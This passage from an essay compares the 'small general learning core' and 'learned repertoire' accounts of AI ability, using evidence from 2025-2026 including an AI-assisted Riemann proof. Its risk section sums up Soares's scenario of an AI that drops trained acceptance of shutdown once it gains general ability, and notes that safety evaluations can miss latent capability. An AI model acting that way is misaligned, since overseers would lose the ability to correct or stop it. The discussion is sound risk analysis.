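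Hanson drew on Doug Lenat, an AI researcher whose program Eurisko Yudkowsky admired for its architecture. Eurisko convinced Lenat that the main obstacle was knowledge, because the more one knows, the faster one can learn. Hanson writes in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* that AIs learn slowly "mainly because they know so little". This claim, made years before GPT-3, is nearly the same as step 5 of the collapse argument. Lenat acted on it by having people write out knowledge by hand for a system called Cyc. Hanson admitted in 2011 that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it had too little content, or the wrong content or format. The knowledge in a language model does speed up learning, so Lenat may have been right that AIs needed more knowledge but wrong about how to supply it.

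Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from the same distinction as Chollet, between learning and performance. Drexler notes that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, and that definitions of superintelligence combine the two. Developers can separate them by using one process to train systems and the trained systems to do jobs. Drexler expects AI to grow as a widening range of such services, including services that develop new ones. Together, these services could do what people fear or hope a superintelligence would do, although no single system would be a general agent. In-context learning makes the separation less clear, because the system that does the job is also learning.

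Quintin Pope disputes the evidence for the core. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on evolution as their single example of an outer process that produced a general learner, and in that example human ability rose sharply. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) argues that this happened for reasons specific to evolution. Genes don't carry what an animal learns during its life, so a fast learner could exist for a very long time without its discoveries adding up. When culture began to preserve discoveries, a lot of unused learning ability was put to use at once. Training a network wastes much less of what is learned, since each step starts from the previous step's weights.

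Pope's reply works better for training than for use, because a frozen model loses whatever it learned in its context when the context ends, much as an animal's discoveries die with it. If engineers gave such models a memory that preserved what they learned as well as culture does, this loss would stop, and the gains might come quickly. This would not require a small core.

### Three claims that people run together

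The dispute is easier to judge after separating three claims: that the general learner is small, that it arrives all at once, and that it works everywhere. Each can be true without the others, though they are easy to mistake for a single claim because Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes hold versions of all three.

**The learner is small.** If Harlow's monkeys did learn win-stay, lose-shift, then an acquired learning ability can be tiny. In the small transformers, the stored-task method grew with every added task, while the general method stayed the same length. The origin reading therefore allows the learner to be small. The collapse argument is more of a threat to this claim when it is read as saying that learners differ only in their priors. If priors consist of knowledge, a good learner has to be as large as what it knows, as Lenat believed.

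Better inference gives the defenders of a core some support. Suppose that a learner's prior leaves 20 bits of a task in contract law missing, and that the learner extracts a share r = 0.05 of the available information. By the formula from the Bayesian case, the learner needs 400 examples. Better knowledge of contracts might cut the missing part to 5 bits and the number of examples to 100. Raising r to 1 instead would cut the number to 20 and also speed up learning twentyfold in chemistry and cookery, as we would expect of a better core.

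But r can't exceed one. Yudkowsky thinks this ceiling lies far above human ability. He may be right, but nobody has measured r for people or language models on the kinds of task that matter. A learner whose r is already 0.5 could at most double its speed by improving its inference.

Large learners such as language models can also generalize far. They might contain a small learner surrounded by knowledge, which Karpathy hopes to extract as a "cognitive core". Separated from that knowledge, it would probably lose much of its ability, since Kirsch and colleagues' transformers learned to label photographs much better with the help of a network already trained on photographs.

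The collapse argument has no bearing on whether an ability arrives all at once, since practice can build one slowly or suddenly. Both camps describe a sudden change, and Hanson explains his with ordinary pieces. He thinks that culture gave early humans only minor benefits until language, free hands and wide ranges supported enough of it, and that it then let humans dominate chimps.

Long tasks can produce a jump too. Suppose a project has 50 steps, each of which must succeed, and failures are independent. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one project in 200. At 99% it finishes 60% of them, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%. The system goes from useless to reliable at finishing projects as its success rate per step rises from 90% to 99.9%. People worried about what a system might accomplish care about finished projects, so a dangerous jump can happen without any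 change in the underlying mechanism.

Yudkowsky limits the compact core to environments with a lot of structure, which would include physics, biology and probably most of what people care about. He doesn't claim that it works everywhere. No learner can do that, because none beats chance averaged over all possible problems.

The reach reading of the collapse argument denies even this weaker version, and the cases don't settle the matter. Some of the learned learners stop at the edge of one family of tasks and others go well past it, but no one has tested any of them on everything from astrophysics to plumbing. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* points to human brains, which can do astrophysics and category theory although evolution never selected for either. This shows that such reach is possible, but people needed centuries of accumulated culture to get there, so either the brain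 or the culture could explain it.

### What each side should have expected of 2025 and 2026

If training had given language models a small mechanism that works across fields, their abilities in different fields should have risen together and ended up fairly close. Under the repertoire hypothesis, those abilities should have varied with the amount of practice each field allows.

Current AIs have very uneven abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) complains that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, but "can't be my video editor". In the same conversation he calls current AIs worse than people at almost everything. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store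 and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which implies that they can't do so now.

But language models' abilities have also risen together. Patel adds that GPT-6 does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did. Yudkowsky had similarly noted that people's scores on different mental tests tend to go together, and took this as a sign of something general underneath. Hanson answered that some overall resource in the brain could produce the same pattern without any special architecture. That answer is hard to dismiss for language models, because each generation has had more computing and data, which would raise every score.

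Some of the unevenness may come from the lack of a single part, durable memory. Editing one person's videos well takes months of learning what that person likes, and a frozen model forgets between sessions. If many jobs are limited in this way, adding durable memory could raise ability in all of them at about the same time. The unevenness would then be weak evidence about how the rest of the system works.

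The two hypotheses also differ about where progress should come from. Hanson expected it from content and computing, and Yudkowsky from insights into architecture. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the improvement in pretraining. Most of the gain came from better filtering and better synthetic text. This supports Hanson, as does a comment under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* that he was right about the importance of human content because the most useful systems rely so heavily on imitating people.

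Yet some general ideas spread. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and those models now help in many other areas. Hanson's view allows for occasional insights like these, but he expected them to be rare and minor, and the transformer was not minor.

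### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the most informative test because so many people made predictions about it. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread out, because they expect a solution to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that seemed unrelated. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

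Levent Alpöge announced his proof with Claude on 20 November. Patel recalls how quickly models had improved. In 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2024 one could barely solve any problem in a school competition, and in 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 OpenAI's model needed 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes problem.

A strict repertoire view did badly in these cases. If language models only worked close to their training, they should have been slowest on problems that generations of experts had failed to solve. Byrnes made a similar mistake in expecting existing human knowledge to be a natural limit for systems that learn mainly by imitation. He also expected language models to remain research tools in the same category as search engines, but Patel cites an Anthropic figure that Claude led more than 26% of the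 company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February.

The compact-core authors did better on mathematics. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, a post from before the Riemann proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) makes a similar point about Millennium problems in general. He thinks that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when an AI solved one, and he has no patience with people who now pick a new threshold each time a model passes the old one.

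But the warning sign was expected to come with broader abilities. A core that could prove the Riemann hypothesis should also be able to learn video editing, and the model that helped to prove it doesn't seem to have mastered every other field. Soares had said that watching AI pass major thresholds with no sharp turn might change his mind, and this looks like such a case. Williams suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so that models can solve the toughest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

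The proof is also partly evidence about a person and a model working together. Anthropic reported that Claude had earlier failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked to, although the attempt produced a new result. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the search for the successful proof from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the mathematician Steven Strogatz described the pair as a skilled jockey on a fast horse.

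The result is 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it unreadable. Until mathematicians have digested the proof, nobody can say whether it contains a new type of mathematics or a new connection, and the two would suit different hypotheses. A very large repertoire should be good at connecting distant areas, because it covers more of them than any person knows. Patel describes recent progress in mathematics as mostly great persistence combined with a superhuman ability to link ideas from neighbouring subjects.

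He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. A core that covered all of thinking should include that ability. Patel replies that these systems solved a Millennium problem without it. That is a fair point about how much they can do, but it doesn't address Ord's point about what they lack.

Byrnes had himself used the Riemann hypothesis as a comparison. He argued that its long resistance didn't prove that the solution was complicated, because many proofs look simple once somebody has found them, and that the core of intelligence might be similar. The first proof turned out to be enormous. This counts only slightly against him, since a shorter one may exist, but it does show that a system can solve a hard problem with a very large solution, without anyone first finding the simple idea.

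On balance, the record fits a broad learned ability that is strongest where a computer can check the answers, because a model can practise those tasks without limit. That is closer to what Hanson expected about unevenness and the value of data. Yudkowsky's expectations held up better on how much training could achieve and how quickly. The record is weaker evidence against Byrnes's main claim, since he was describing an algorithm that nobody has built.

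### What follows for risk

A model whose learning ability came from data need not stop where the data stop, because the origin of an ability doesn't limit how strong it can become or how far it extends. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which passed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. Its skill was narrow and entirely learned. The Riemann proof is a similar example from a much broader system.

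If ability grows with coverage, forecasters can ask which fields have plenty of data, which allow automatic checking, and which need slow experience in the real world, and expect progress roughly in that order. Progress in mathematics and coding fit this order, but the predicted dates were wrong, as the superforecasters' 10% shows. This kind of forecast is therefore more useful for predicting which fields will advance next than when they will.

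Gradual growth also doesn't have to be slow or safe. Patel expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, because it has many checkable measures, and then to speed up everything else. Paul Christiano, long a leading advocate of the view that AI would progress fairly smoothly, now sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (interview discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts it at more than 50%. They agreed that even the lower figure calls for a plan.

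A threshold in learning ability would be much harder to see coming. Most safety tests measure what a model can do at the time, but a model that learns well may fail a test and work out the answer later, as Byrnes points out about systems that keep learning. Similarly, the official test missed ability that GPT-5.6 Sol already had with frozen weights, since two software settings nearly tripled its score on the public ARC games. In the small transformers, the training error kept falling and gave no sign that the network was switching from one method to another.

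In the discussion under *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, Byrnes's review of the debate, participants disagree about how reassuring the record so far is. One expects abilities to scale smoothly, so that people learn from each generation of models and fix the problems they find, though he concedes that self-improvement without human involvement could upset this. Another, who admits to being uncharitable, restates his view as the inference that no sharp turn will ever happen because none has happened yet. That is unfair, since he had named a condition under which he would be wrong. But a smooth past is weak evidence against a change that would leave no trace beforehand.

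The two hypotheses also lead to different worries about behaviour. Soares imagines a company that trains its AI to accept being switched off in various video games and to answer moral questions well. The company concludes that controlling the AI was easy. If the AI then acquires a general core, he expects it to stop following those lessons wherever they conflict with getting things done. Yudkowsky adds that prediction errors get corrected because they don't match what happens, but a wrong goal that happens to produce good behaviour in training gets no such correction.

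Under the repertoire hypothesis, the same training would be less likely to collapse all at once. Good behaviour, like ability, would have to extend to each new area, and it could lag where practice for ability is easy to get and practice for good conduct is not. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and hopes that people can control the motivations and options of increasingly powerful AIs well enough to use their labour. Such a plan needs a period in which the systems are useful but still controllable, and the sudden arrival of a general learner might leave no such period.

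For governments, the size of the learner matters more than its origin. Training today's leading models takes data centres that few companies can afford, and an inspector can find a data centre. If Byrnes is right about the consumer graphics card, tens of thousands of people could train a superintelligence, and inspecting data centres would do little good. Rules for large training runs would therefore work best if abilities grow as training covers more tasks, which is also the case that gives more warning.

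Testing learning speed directly would help under either hypothesis. An evaluator could give each new model unfamiliar tasks from fields that have little in common, let it keep its notes and reasoning, and record how much practice it needs in each field. Faster learning in only one or two fields would suggest extra training there. If the practice needed fell by a similar factor in every field at once, including fields the developer had no reason to train for, greater knowledge of any one subject would be a poor explanation, and the evaluator would have reason to suspect that the new model is better at learning.
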